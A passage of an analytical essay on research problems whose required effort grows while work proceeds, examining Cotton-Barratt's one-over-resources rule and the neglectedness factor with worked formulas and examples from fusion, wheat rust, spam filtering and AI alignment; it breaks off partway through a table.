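# Research problems whose required effort grows while the work goes on

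## The one-over-resources rule and the fixed difficulty it assumes

Some research problems need more effort the longer people take to solve them. For example, a fungus can evolve after plant breeders develop wheat that resists it, and attackers can look for a new way into a computer system after a security team closes one. Yet people who choose between research problems mostly reason as though each problem needed an unknown but fixed amount of effort. The one-over-resources rule, a rule of thumb that some philanthropic funders and career advisers use, comes from that assumption. Under this rule, the chance that one more unit of effort solves a problem is proportional to one over the effort the problem has received so far. An extra researcher-year would therefore be about ten times as likely to solve a problem that has received 100 researcher-years as a similar one that has received 1,000.

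The derivation comes from *How to Treat Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, in which Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) worked out how the chance of success depends on past effort. He was writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford. Later that year, in *Estimating Cost-Effectiveness for Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, he turned that chance into a value per dollar. Both essays are short, and he openly acknowledges their simplifying assumptions. The assumption that matters most for crop diseases or computer security is that the difficulty stays fixed, and he gave it two sentences.

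### From an unknown threshold to one over z

Cotton-Barratt was considering questions like how hard it is to build an economically efficient fusion reactor, or to settle the Goldbach conjecture in number theory. In 2014 nobody could estimate either difficulty, even to the nearest factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner can estimate its cost. For problems of unknown difficulty, he proposed a deliberately crude model in which a problem is completely solved once total effort reaches D, its difficulty, and not solved at all before then. The total effort so far is z, measured in a single unit such as dollars or researcher-years.

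Since nobody knows D, the rest of the derivation concerns beliefs about D. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for real ignorance is that, for any value X, you would put at most 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X. He approximated such a belief with a log-uniform prior, which makes every doubling of the difficulty equally likely between a lower bound x, where a solution first becomes plausible, and an upper bound y. The prior's width on a logarithmic scale is w = ln(y/x), and y must be at least about 2,000 times x to pass the 30% test.

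The chance of success by effort z is the share of the box that z has covered:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Differentiate with respect to z and you get the contribution of one more unit:

chance from one more unit = 1/(zw)

The 1/z comes entirely from spreading belief about D evenly over percentage increases. One more researcher-year is a 1% increase on 100 researcher-years but only a 0.1% increase on 1,000.

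Somebody deciding today knows a little more than this, because the field has spent z and has not succeeded. So D must be larger than z. Cut off the part of the box below z, rescale what remains so that it again adds up to one, and the figure becomes

chance from one more unit, after z without success = 1/(z ln(y/z))

For a problem with x at 10 researcher-years and y at 100,000, the width is 9.2. Before any work starts, the chance of success within the first 100 researcher-years is a quarter, and the 101st adds about 0.11%. If the first 100 fail, the 101st has a slightly higher chance of success, 0.14%. After 1,000 failed researcher-years, the next one has a 0.022% chance. Effort has gone up tenfold, but the chance per unit has fallen by a factor of only 6.7, because y is now closer. So "proportional to 1/z" is an approximation here, though a decent one while y is far away.

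A second argument leads to nearly the same rule. Someone with no idea of the scale of D should hold a prior with no preferred scale, which means a power law. After z units without success, this becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds some higher level d is (z/d)^α. The next unit then succeeds with chance α/z. If α = 1, the next doubling of effort has an even chance of success, whether z is ten or ten million. Cotton-Barratt credits this model to Fallenstein and Mennen, who proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI.

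Cotton-Barratt himself objects to the log-uniform shape, pointing out for instance that a known slow method requiring 100,000 units would put a spike in the distribution there. When a reader asked what happens if the problem is impossible, he replied under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that you multiply everything by the probability that a solution exists.

### What a dollar for fusion buys

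To turn a chance of success into a value, Cotton-Barratt's December essay considered a funder who adds one dollar to a field that other people also fund. That dollar will rarely decide whether anyone ever solves the problem, but will mostly bring the solution forward. If the solution would come in year n, when the world spends R(n) on the problem, an extra dollar today moves it forward by 1/R(n) of a year. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is then worth B/R(n). Its expected value is the sum, over all years, of B/R(n) multiplied by the chance that the solution comes in year n.

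To get a usable answer he assumed that spending grows at a constant rate, that the box describes the difficulty, and that B stays the same. The growth rate then cancels. Faster growth makes success likelier in any given year, but it also means that one dollar buys less time. What remains is

value per dollar = pB / (R(0) ln(y/z))

where R(0) is this year's spending and p is the chance of success before total spending reaches y.

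For fusion, he assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount spent so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the value is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for every dollar spent. He took this as a hint that the world may be underinvesting in fusion, and asked for better numbers.

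The growth rate has dropped out of the formula, but it still determines how long solutions take to arrive. Suppose fusion spending grows by 3% a year. Total spending then takes about 156 years to reach a hundred times today's level, the chance of success in any one year is around 0.3%, and half of the $22 comes from solutions more than 23 years away. The $22 therefore depends on a dollar of research from 2014 counting in full towards the same threshold for decades. That seems a fair assumption for fusion, since the physics of plasma does not change as reactor designs improve. But the threshold can still move somewhat because fusion has to work "economically", and if other sources of power get cheaper, engineers have to build a better reactor to compete.

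### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following.

1. There is a single threshold. Effort below D leaves the problem unsolved, and effort at D solves it.
2. The threshold does not move. D is the same number when the work ends as when it began.
3. Belief about D is log-uniform, or close to it over the range that matters.
4. Units of effort add up. A researcher-year from 1990 and one from 2020 each add one to z.
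5. A solved problem stays solved.

Cotton-Barratt argued for the third, and he conceded to a commenter that the first, all-or-nothing success, "is not always a good model". The fifth comes from his restricting himself to problems "we only need to solve once". Research questions are his central case, because answering a question a second time is trivial. His value calculation also depends on the fifth, since a solution is worth so much because it keeps benefiting everyone who later uses it.

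Premise 2 is harder to spot because it enters through two steps, the update on failure and the derivative. In the update, spending z without success shows that D is above z, and that fact carries over to future work only if future work has to reach the same D. Taking the derivative to get 1/(zw) means varying z while holding the belief about D fixed. If extra effort raises D, or D rises while effort accumulates, the slope of the box no longer gives the gain from one more unit.

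Cotton-Barratt partly noticed this. "Assuming a fixed difficulty is a simplification", he wrote, because resources are not all alike and researchers may get lucky or unlucky. He believed that neither would change the estimates by much, and he was probably right about both. Luck can be included in the prior. Suppose it can halve or double the effort a problem takes. If the prior is a box spanning four orders of magnitude, this blurs the two ends but leaves the middle exactly as flat as before, so 1/(zw) still holds there. Mixed resources can be converted to a common unit. If a year of an expert's time is worth three of a novice's, it counts as three, which changes the units of z without changing the form of 1/z.

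Neither reply accounts for drift in the required effort. Luck is as likely to halve that effort as to double it, but drift only raises it. A threshold that doubles every ten years is sixteen times higher after forty, and averaging doesn't remove the increase. The drift may come from the passage of time, the work itself or an opponent, and it can depend on z, the quantity that the formula treats as free to vary.

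The December essay comes closer to allowing for growing difficulty when Cotton-Barratt compares a dollar of research now with a dollar of research next year. He remarks that the interest rate should also reflect any change in the cost of research. This accounts for rising research costs when a funder is deciding when to buy effort, but it keeps D fixed and still counts all earlier effort at full value.

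Later models of unknown difficulty also keep the premise that difficulty is fixed. In Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an agent tries one approach after another without knowing whether the problem is easy or hard. The difficulty is set by chance once, at the start, and the paper leaves to future work the case where it changes in response to the solver's actions. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) drops the threshold. Each unit of effort instead raises the log-odds of success by a set amount α, so at probability p it raises the probability by αp(1−p). That gain is largest when the odds are even and tiny when success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless. But the starting odds are again an unknown constant, so the model gives up premise 1 while keeping something very like premise 2.

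### How the rule became "neglectedness"

The idea that extra work achieves less on crowded problems is older than the formula. According to *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed a way of comparing causes around 2013 for the research programme that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked whether a cause was important, tractable and uncrowded. Cotton-Barratt found that his own result matched this three-factor model, though he had not set out to reproduce it. For a funder who pays for all the research on a problem, he valued doing a dollar's worth of research now instead of a year later at kB/z, where B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness, and k, which equals p/ln(y/z), is its tractability.

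80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, built the formal version into its advice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three factors so that they multiply out to the good done per extra dollar:

- scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem;
- solvability is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve;
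- neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives, so that an extra dollar is a larger proportional increase.

Each factor gets a score, and two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem that receives $100,000 a year or less scores 12 for neglectedness, and one that receives $100 billion scores 0. By 80,000 Hours' figures, factory farming is more than 1,000 times as neglected as global health. The second definition originally used a qualitative score, which the organisation later replaced with the effect of doubling resources, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

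Multiplying the factors always gives good done per dollar, because the percentages cancel. The one-over-resources rule also assumes that solvability stays about the same as effort increases. Without that assumption, you can infer very little from a low level of spending. 80,000 Hours makes the assumption, saying that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". Its career guide article *How to choose which world problem to focus on* concludes that a problem with ten times the resources of another of similar scale is roughly ten times harder to make progress on. For people who doubt the assumption, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder offer an alternative that replaces neglectedness with a factor they call leverage, which also allows for constant or increasing returns.

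80,000 Hours is somewhat inconsistent about which effort to count. For a problem that needs a one-off solution, such as a malaria vaccine, it notes that the relevant figure is the spending over the entire history of the research, but its scoring table uses annual spending. If spending grows at a steady rate, the total is a fixed multiple of the latest year's spending, 21 times at 5% growth and 3 times at 50%. Two fields that each spend $10 million a year could therefore have spent $210 million and $30 million in total. The chance that the next unit succeeds depends on the total z, while the time an extra dollar saves depends on the annual figure, which is why the fusion formula contains R(0). If the target moves, some of the old effort may no longer count.

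Neglectedness matters so much in these comparisons because tractability appears to vary so little. In k = p/ln(y/z), the upper bound y is a guess, but it is inside a logarithm, so raising it from ten times the present effort to a million times changes k only by a factor of six. Lizka Vaintrob (2025), in *ITN 201: Pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in such back-of-the-envelope calculations, summarises a further argument. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, to make the same progress, and few problems that people take seriously look that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved completely by a single doubling, which is also rare. So most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, whereas the spending in 80,000 Hours' table covers a millionfold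 range.

Vaintrob thinks the core of this argument is sound but its use is often sloppy. Her best example begins with a plan to vaccinate 100 people. If we redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach, its importance rises about a thousandfold. Under the argument, tractability can fall by a hundredfold at most, so the plan now looks ten times better, though the money still goes to the same 100 people. Another difficulty is that the argument assumes that the problem stays the same as effort grows, and a field whose total effort grows by 7% a year takes about a century to grow a thousandfold.

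Defenders of the rule can answer such complaints by saying that it is only an ignorance prior, to be used by people who know nothing about a problem's structure and abandoned once they learn something. This matches how Cotton-Barratt originally presented his formulas, which he called "models-from-ignorance" and offered as "a starting point if you don't know where to begin". This is a good defence of the log-uniform shape but a weaker one of premise 2, because the ignorance is about the size of a number. A plant scientist may have no idea how much work lasting resistance to wheat rust would take and still know that rust evolves.

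If D means the total effort spent by the time the solution arrives, rather than today's requirement, one can still be log-uniform about it, but its value depends on how much effort the field supplies each year. Suppose a problem needs 600 researcher-years today, the requirement rises by 40 a year, and a field supplies 100 a year. The field succeeds after ten years, with a total of 1,000. If it supplied 200 a year, it would succeed in three years and nine months, with a total of 750. Either total can serve as D for forecasting if the field keeps to the matching plan, but not for deciding whether to add effort. On the slower plan, one extra researcher-year at the outset brings the solution forward by a sixtieth of a year, while the fixed-difficulty formula gives a hundredth.

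## What it means for the required effort to grow

If a problem needs 600 researcher-years today and 40 more every year, its difficulty depends on the date. D(t) is the total effort that would be enough to solve the problem at date t, with the standard of success fixed at the start and effort counted in the same unit throughout. The field solves the problem at the first date when its effort so far, z(t), reaches D(t). A moving target is a problem for which D(t) changes while people work on it, or while they rely on the solution.

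D(t) can depend on the work already done as well as on the date. If extra work provokes a response, a field that puts in 200 researcher-years a year will face a different D(t) from one that puts in 100. The definition allows for this because D(t) is the effort that would be enough at t, given everything that has happened by then.

A target has risen if an amount of work that would have been enough at an earlier date would not be enough now. In the example, 600 researcher-years would be enough to finish the job at the start but 400 too few ten years later.

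### Four look-alikes

Estimates of the required effort, D, often rise even when D itself stays the same. Under a log-uniform prior from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, the median estimate of D is 1,000 before any work starts and 10,000 after 1,000 researcher-years without success. Under Cotton-Barratt's Pareto model with α = 1, the median is always twice the effort so far, so it keeps rising until the problem is solved. Rising estimates are therefore poor evidence that D is growing. It is much better evidence if a method that used to work has stopped working, or if somebody can measure a change in what the solution has to beat.

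Progress can also slow down while the total required effort stays fixed. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the first takes one researcher-year, and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. The first nine steps take 511 researcher-years and the tenth takes 512. People on the ninth step will rightly feel that the work keeps getting harder, but D has been 1,023 since the beginning. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework, concludes that if a breakthrough needs a fixed number of work-hours and yields nothing until it is complete, every hour contributes equally, because somebody has to do the hard steps as well as the easy ones. That conclusion fails if the total grows, because an hour that comes early enough can let the field finish before the later increases.

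A deadline limits the time available to reach D without changing D. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) applies the log-uniform model to all-or-nothing problems without including time, and finm explains in a reply to Cotton-Barratt that "solving" there means solving by some date or before some other event. Cotton-Barratt had pointed out that his own method, which values extra work by the time it saves, goes wrong mainly in such cases. Suppose D is 600 researcher-years and the solution must arrive within five years. At the start, 120 researcher-years a year would be enough. If the field spends only 100 a year for three years, it needs 150 a year for the remaining two, even though D is still 600.

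When the required effort grows during the work, the same total effort can succeed if it comes early and fail if it comes late. With a deadline, only the total done by the date matters, so work in the first year counts the same as work in the last. A deadline can be written as a required effort D(t) that jumps to infinity on the date, but this obscures the practical difference.

People also redefine their goals. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. A day after the announcement, independent mathematicians said that several proof-checkers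 had confirmed every step. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, respond with a new definition, under which a proof must be something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. Anyone who adopts their definition has more work to do. But nothing has made it harder to establish whether the hypothesis is true, so they have set a second problem and left the first where it was. (They could reply that this is what mathematicians always wanted from a proof. In that case the task was larger than it looked, which is the first look-alike again.)

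Redefinition is the hardest of the four to separate from real movement, because a fixed standard can refer to something that changes, as "cheaper than other sources of electricity" does. It helps to write down at the start how a judge should decide whether the problem is solved, including any prices or opponents to look up at the time of judging. The target has moved if a judge following the same instructions would demand more work ten years later, while the problem has been redefined if somebody has had to rewrite the instructions.

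### What moves the target

In the simplest case, the required effort grows as time passes. Chemicals from a leaking tank, for example, spread further through the groundwater each year, so the clean-up gets larger whether or not anybody is working on it. D then depends only on the date, and the people doing the work can only try to work faster than D grows.

The work itself can also increase the required effort. Planners who add lanes to a jammed road may draw more drivers onto it, so they need still more lanes to end the jam. The drivers are responding to the improved road, not trying to defeat the planners, and this response would stop if the planners stopped building.

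Opponents try to defeat the work, as attackers do in computer security. Their effort raises D, while the solvers' effort raises z. It is easy to count an opponent's effort towards z by mistake. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate campaigners, some of whom promote nuclear power while others fight it. Even if the two campaigns cancelled each other out, 80,000 Hours' definition would count the work of both as resources going to climate change, and the problem would look less neglected. A third party can also raise D without hostility, by changing the target for its own reasons, and may not know that anyone is aiming at it.

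In the last kind, the solution works at first but later fails. For example, a drug cures an infection until the bacteria become resistant. In this case z reached D, but D later rose above z again. This breaks the premise that a solved problem stays solved, so a success may bring eight years of benefits instead of fifty.

Most cases have more than one of these causes, but the main one determines whether extra work increases the required effort and whether anyone could keep that effort from growing.

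### Targets that fall

D(t) can also fall, usually because tools improve. In May 2026, Howlett's *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* described the Riemann hypothesis as a million-dollar problem that hardly anyone was trying to solve. On 12 August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November.

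A better tool explains the fall in effort more simply than the possibility that the hypothesis had always been easier than people thought. Nobody could rule out that possibility from a single result, but De Toffoli and Duede also list an AI disproof in May of a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, a proof in September for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds of further solutions in October. Mathematicians would have had to overestimate the difficulty of all of these separately. The fall is in human effort, and it may be smaller in dollars once the cost of running the models is included.

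A better tool does not scale down the whole of D, because it arrives too late to help with the work already done. Say that D is 1,000 researcher-years, the field has spent z, and a new tool makes each later researcher-year count for m old ones. The new total is

D after the tool = z + (1,000 − z)/m

If a tool that makes researchers ten times as productive arrives after 500 researcher-years of work (z = 500, m = 10), the total required effort falls from 1,000 researcher-years to 550. It would have been 100 if the tool had been available from the start. Alternatively, you can leave D at 1,000 and count each researcher-year after the tool arrives as ten. Both methods give the same result, but combining them would count the speedup twice.

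### Hard cases

An open conjecture is the clearest example of a problem that stays fixed while people work on it. Its truth and the length of its shortest proof do not depend on anything mathematicians do. The human effort required to settle it can fall, as it has for the Riemann hypothesis. It would rise only if people lost knowledge, for instance if the only specialists who understood a partial proof died without teaching anyone.

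Fusion can be a fixed or a moving target, depending on the standard for success. Physics fixes what it takes to get more energy out of a reactor than goes in. If the plant must also undercut solar power, which keeps getting cheaper, the makers of solar panels are third parties who unintentionally raise D(t). Cheaper solar power also lowers the benefit B in Cotton-Barratt's calculation, because the world would gain less from a fusion plant. This effect is separate from the rise in D(t), and an analyst who confuses the two will misjudge both.

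Spam filtering fits the definition less well. Catching every unwanted message in last year's archive is a fixed task, and a filter that did it once will always do it. But email users want to keep spam out of today's inbox, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. The problem may never be finished, so it is odd to ask for "the total effort at which it is solved." For a problem like this, the better measure is the keep-up rate, the annual effort at which the defenders neither gain nor lose ground.

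Breeders solve a crop disease when they release a wheat variety that resists every strain of fungus in the fields. A variety that seems to meet this standard can still fail a few years later, even though its seeds have not changed. If the strain that infects it evolved or arrived after the release, the standard became harder to meet. If the strain was already in the fields but so rare that the breeders missed it, the variety never met the standard, and they were wrong to think they had solved the problem. A diseased field looks the same to a farmer in either case, so telling them apart takes samples from before the release.

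AI alignment means making an AI system act as its developers intend. Whether the required effort grows depends on the aim of the work. Aligning one unchanging system is a fixed problem. If the aim is a method that works on whatever system companies deploy next, each stronger system raises D(t), assuming that stronger systems are harder to align. The company that builds the stronger system may also employ the alignment researchers, and their work may help it build that system sooner, so the growth can come from both a third party and the work itself. Not every problem in the field grows this way. Cotton-Barratt's examples of problems of unknown difficulty include writing down a concrete description of human values, which would not obviously have to be redone for a new system.

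### Redescribing a moving target as a series of fixed ones

A defender of the one-over-resources rule can object that a problem's difficulty only seems to grow because the problem is described too loosely. On this view, researchers don't align "AI" in general, but a system with one level of capability and then a system with another. Similarly, breeders develop wheat that resists this year's strains, and later wheat that resists the next. Each of these is a separate problem with a constant difficulty, so the rule applies to each in turn.

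Logically, a problem whose required effort grows can always be split into separate problems of fixed difficulty. For any date s, we can define the problem "meet the standard as it stands at s", whose difficulty is the single number D(s). finm rightly says that it is up to us to define what the "problem" is.

Once a field has worked on the first problem in a series, the effort needed to solve the second depends on how much of that work carries over. Suppose researchers spent 1,000 researcher-years aligning one system, and aligning its successor from scratch would take 1,500. They need 500 more if all the earlier work carries over, 1,000 more if half does, and 1,500 more if none does. The description "align a system of this capability" fits all three cases, so it doesn't specify how much work remains.

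The rule cannot be used to work out how much of the earlier work carries over to the new problem, because that share is needed to set z. If all of it carries over, z is 1,000. If one per cent does, z is 10, and the next researcher-year looks 100 times as likely to succeed as it does with full carry-over. If none does, z is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Against neglectedness* describes a related fault in 80,000 Hours' definition of solvability, which breaks down for any problem that nobody has worked on.

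Even the factor of 100 does not hold here. If the successor is harder to align than the first system, aligning it from scratch must take more than 1,000 researcher-years. With the equivalent of only 10 already done, the next researcher-year has no chance of finishing the job, though it does bring the finish closer. In the derivation, the lower bound x has risen above z, and 1/(zw) holds only when z is between x and y. A funder who treated the successor as a new and neglected problem would be using the rule outside the range where it holds.

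Each fixed problem in the series also has something like a deadline, set by whoever builds the next system, because a method that works only on today's system is worth much less once that system has been replaced. Redescription therefore replaces one changing difficulty with a list of fixed difficulties, a list of dates and a carry-over figure for each step. This can be a good way to organise the work, and may be the simplest when carry-over is complete or close to zero, but it still requires all the information in D(t).

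The defender could instead define the problem by the last member of the series, say "align the most capable system that anyone will ever build", which would give a single fixed D. This works only if the series has an end, which spam filtering may not have, and if people can work on the final version now. Wheat breeders, for example, cannot test their wheat against a strain that has yet to evolve.

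### Probabilities that are partly forecasts

The difficulty D of a fixed problem is already determined, even if nobody knows it. For example, the shortest proof of a theorem is as long today as it was a century ago. A probability for D therefore reflects only our ignorance. When the required effort grows over time, the difficulty D(t) depends partly on events that have not happened yet, including decisions people have yet to make, so a probability for D(t) is partly a forecast of those decisions.

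Specialists in planning under uncertainty call uncertainty endogenous when it depends on the planner's decisions. They distinguish two types, and *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) gives clear examples of both. In the first, a decision determines when the planner learns a fact that was already settled, as when an oil company cannot know the size of an oilfield until it starts drilling. In the second, a decision changes the probabilities themselves, as when a company cuts the price of its product and makes high demand more likely. Cotton-Barratt's update after failure resembles the first type, since each unit of effort reveals a bit more about a D that was there from the start. Work on a moving target can resemble the second type and often resembles both, which makes the results hard to interpret, because a failure may mean that D was always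 high or that the work has pushed it up.

Ordinary planning models exclude the price-cut type. In *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Pantuso and Hewitt (2025) say that a fundamental assumption of the standard two-stage model is that the probabilities are known and independent of the decision. They let the probabilities depend on the decision by sorting the possible decisions into groups, each with its own probability distribution, and comparing expected costs across the groups. As an invented example for D, suppose the difficulty of aligning new AI systems is log-uniform between 10 and 1,000 researcher-years if companies develop them slowly, and log-uniform between 100 and 10,000 if they develop them quickly. The chance that 500 researcher-years will be enough is 85% in the slow case and 35% in the fast one. An outsider who thinks the two cases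 equally likely should say 60%. That figure is useless to anyone who can influence the pace, because it averages the cases they are choosing between.

There is no general formula to replace 1/z. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the mathematics depends strongly on how decisions and uncertainty are related, and that existing methods solve only specific classes of problem. So a researcher has to work out the returns to effort separately for each kind of mover.

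Philosophers met the same difficulty in the theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Leonard Savage's version of the theory is plausible only if the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the agent's acts. Somebody deciding whether to quit smoking naturally thinks about how long she will live, but that depends on whether she smokes. To keep the theory, she has to replace "how long I live" with "how my body is disposed to react to smoking", which is the same whatever she does. A similar replacement works for D(t). How strongly attackers would respond to better defences may be a settled fact, even if the resulting difficulty is not, and one can be ignorant about that response in the way Cotton-Barratt was ignorant about D. The problem, according to the encyclopedia, is that the modeller must already know which facts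 are independent of the choice. For crop diseases or computer security, that is a large part of what researchers are trying to find out.

Richard Jeffrey's alternative avoids the replacement by making every probability conditional on the act. To value an act, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability given the act, then adds the results. D(t) therefore has a separate distribution for each plan, much as in Pantuso and Hewitt's model. But funders may spend most on problems they already know to be hard, so high spending can be evidence of a high D without having raised it. Someone choosing a budget needs to know what the budget would cause, so causal decision theory assigns probabilities to what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes him as saying that each one specifies how the things an agent cares about "do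 and do not depend causally" on what the agent does now.

Some philosophers, among them Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that you cannot rationally assign probabilities to your own choices while you are still deliberating. Hájek rejects this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, partly because you would then also be unable to assign probabilities to things that depend on your choice. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying. By the same reasoning, the head of a security agency deciding whether to double its budget couldn't assign a probability to a difficulty that depends on the decision.

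Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, accept that the gap spreads but think it is harmless. They compare a person who is deliberating to a detective who is considering new evidence. She has dropped her old estimate and hasn't reached a new one, and nobody finds this paradoxical. The gap affects only her, since onlookers can still estimate what she will conclude. On this view, an outside forecaster can give a single probability for D(t), but the agency head cannot while she is deliberating. The disagreement matters little for a small donor, whose own choice hardly affects D(t) and who is mostly forecasting what other people will do. It matters more for an agency or company large enough to affect D(t) substantially. But even Spohn and Levi's restriction applies only to probabilities for the choice itself and for what follows from it. The agency head can still estimate the difficulty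 she would face with the larger budget and with the present one, and she needs both estimates to decide.

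## Targets that grow with the calendar

The sea rises at the same speed whether or not a city is designing flood barriers. A planner can therefore forecast the required effort, D, without forecasting anyone's budget. This is the kind of moving target for which the one-over-resources rule is most likely to hold, and it mostly does when the problem has a deadline.

### A deadline turns the drift into one more unknown

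Suppose the city needs a barrier that works in ten years' time, and nobody can say to within a factor of ten how much research the design will take. The requirement may climb steadily until then, or stall and jump. The path makes no difference, because the design has to pass one test on one date T. The difficulty on that date, D(T), is a single unknown number, so with a log-uniform belief about it the earlier derivation goes through unchanged:

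chance from one more unit = 1/(z(T) w)

where z(T) is all the effort that the field will have put in by the deadline.

The formula also works when a planner knows the drift exactly. Suppose a field has spent 100 researcher-years without success, and its researchers believe that today's requirement is log-uniform between 100 and 100,000. If the requirement grows by 20% a year, compounded continuously, it will be 7.4 times as large at a deadline ten years away. It will then be log-uniform between about 740 and 740,000, but the distribution's width on a log scale, w, will still be ln 1,000, or 6.9. At 120 researcher-years a year, the field will have accumulated 1,300 by the deadline, which gives it an 8% chance of success, compared with 37% if there were no drift. One more researcher-year adds 0.011 percentage points in both cases, because the drift changes neither w nor the total effort. Uncertainty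 about the growth rate would only blur the ends of the distribution.

Under this defence, z no longer means the effort so far. A funder who put today's 100 researcher-years into the formula would get 0.14 percentage points, which is thirteen times too much. Cotton-Barratt (2015) used the corrected rule in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He took the marginal chance of success to be proportional to one over the total resources that a problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. He applied this to safety work on general-purpose AI, comparing work for a world in which such AI arrives within two decades with work for one in which it arrives in the five decades after that.

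Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median guess was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. They also thought that work done now was about 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Multiplying these three figures gives an extra unit of work about three times as much value if it is aimed at early arrival. This assumes that extra work today doesn't change how much other people do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that a field made 1% larger today stays 1% larger permanently, and work on the late problem came out about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. He thought the true answer was somewhere between the two results.

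His model has no term for a target that rises between the early date and the late one. The fuller version has a difficulty ratio, but this measures how many orders of magnitude each belief covers, and he left it out of the simple version because it could hardly exceed two. The omission is justified by the argument above. Even if late-arriving AI is a hundred times harder to make safe, the marginal comparison stays the same as long as the work done by each date falls inside the box for that date.

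That proviso can fail. If the field in the example works at 60 researcher-years a year, it reaches the deadline with 700, which is below the bottom of the box at 740. It then has no chance of success, and one more researcher-year would not change that. The belief about D(T) has to include a lower bound carried over from today, because the field knows that 100 researcher-years have not been enough. If it also believes that the required effort grows by 20% a year, it has to conclude that fewer than 740 won't be enough in ten years.

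An uncertain deadline causes less trouble. The planner averages 1/z(T) over the possible dates, as Cotton-Barratt notes, and early dates count for more in that average. If the total by the deadline is equally likely to be 200 or 2,000 researcher-years, an extra researcher-year is worth as much as it would be in a field certain to reach 364. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a full model of this sort, with both the arrival date of advanced AI and the research needed to make it safe unknown. None of the model's six inputs makes the research requirement larger when the date is later.

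### A target that grows by a fixed percentage

Many moving targets have no deadline. Farmers would welcome a more heat-tolerant wheat in any year, so how the requirement changes over time now matters. The formulas for this case are simple extensions of Cotton-Barratt's model, not established results, and they assume that a solved problem stays solved.

Let the requirement grow at a constant rate g from its present value D0:

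D(t) = D0·e^(gt)

The field succeeds when z reaches D0·e^(gt). Divide both sides by e^(gt), and the condition becomes

z·e^(−gt) reaches D0

The left side is relative effort, the effort so far divided by the factor by which the requirement has grown. The right side is a fixed unknown number again, so the log-uniform box applies to it. What the box measures is the logarithm of relative effort, ln z − gt. If the field adds r units a year, this logarithm rises by r/z − g a year, and dividing by the width gives

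yearly chance of success = (r/z − g)/w

This holds while the figure is positive and relative effort is at its highest level so far. (It is the chance as judged at the start. After further failures, replace w with the part of the box that remains.)

The formula has two parts. The first, r/(zw), is the chance that the one-over-resources rule gives for r units of work. The second, g/w, is a fixed amount that the drift subtracts each year. In the example, where z is 100 and g is 20%, the drift subtracts 2.9 percentage points a year. A field that works at 60 researcher-years a year has a yearly chance of 8.7% before this subtraction and 5.8% after it.

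The two parts cancel when r = gz. This is the keep-up rate, which is 20 researcher-years a year for a field with 100 researcher-years behind it. It is proportional to z, so it rises as the field works, reaching 40 a year at 200 researcher-years. To keep relative effort at its starting level for ten years, the field would have to build up from 20 researcher-years a year to 148.

A constant budget must therefore fall behind sooner or later. Relative effort peaks when z = r/g, which happens after

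1/g − z₀/r years

where z₀ is the effort at the start. However large r is, this is less than 1/g, which in the example is five years. A field with a constant budget has its whole chance of success in those first five years. If it hasn't succeeded by then, its total effort goes on growing, but each year leaves it further from the goal.

Write s for the annual effort as a multiple of the initial keep-up rate, so s = r/(g·z₀). At the peak, total effort has grown by a factor of s, which contributes ln s. Against this, the target has been growing for (1 − 1/s)/g years, which takes away 1 − 1/s. So for s above 1,

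chance of ever succeeding = (ln s − 1 + 1/s)/w

and for s of 1 or less it is zero. The table gives the result for five budgets. For comparison, the last column applies Cotton-Barratt's original formula to a fixed target with the same starting belief. It needs a time limit, because against a fixed target every one of these budgets succeeds eventually.

| Annual effort (researcher-years) | Multiple of keep-up rate (s) | Years until relative effort peaks | Chance of ever succeeding, target growing 20% a year | Chance within ten years, fixed target |
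|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0% | 13% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1% | 20% |
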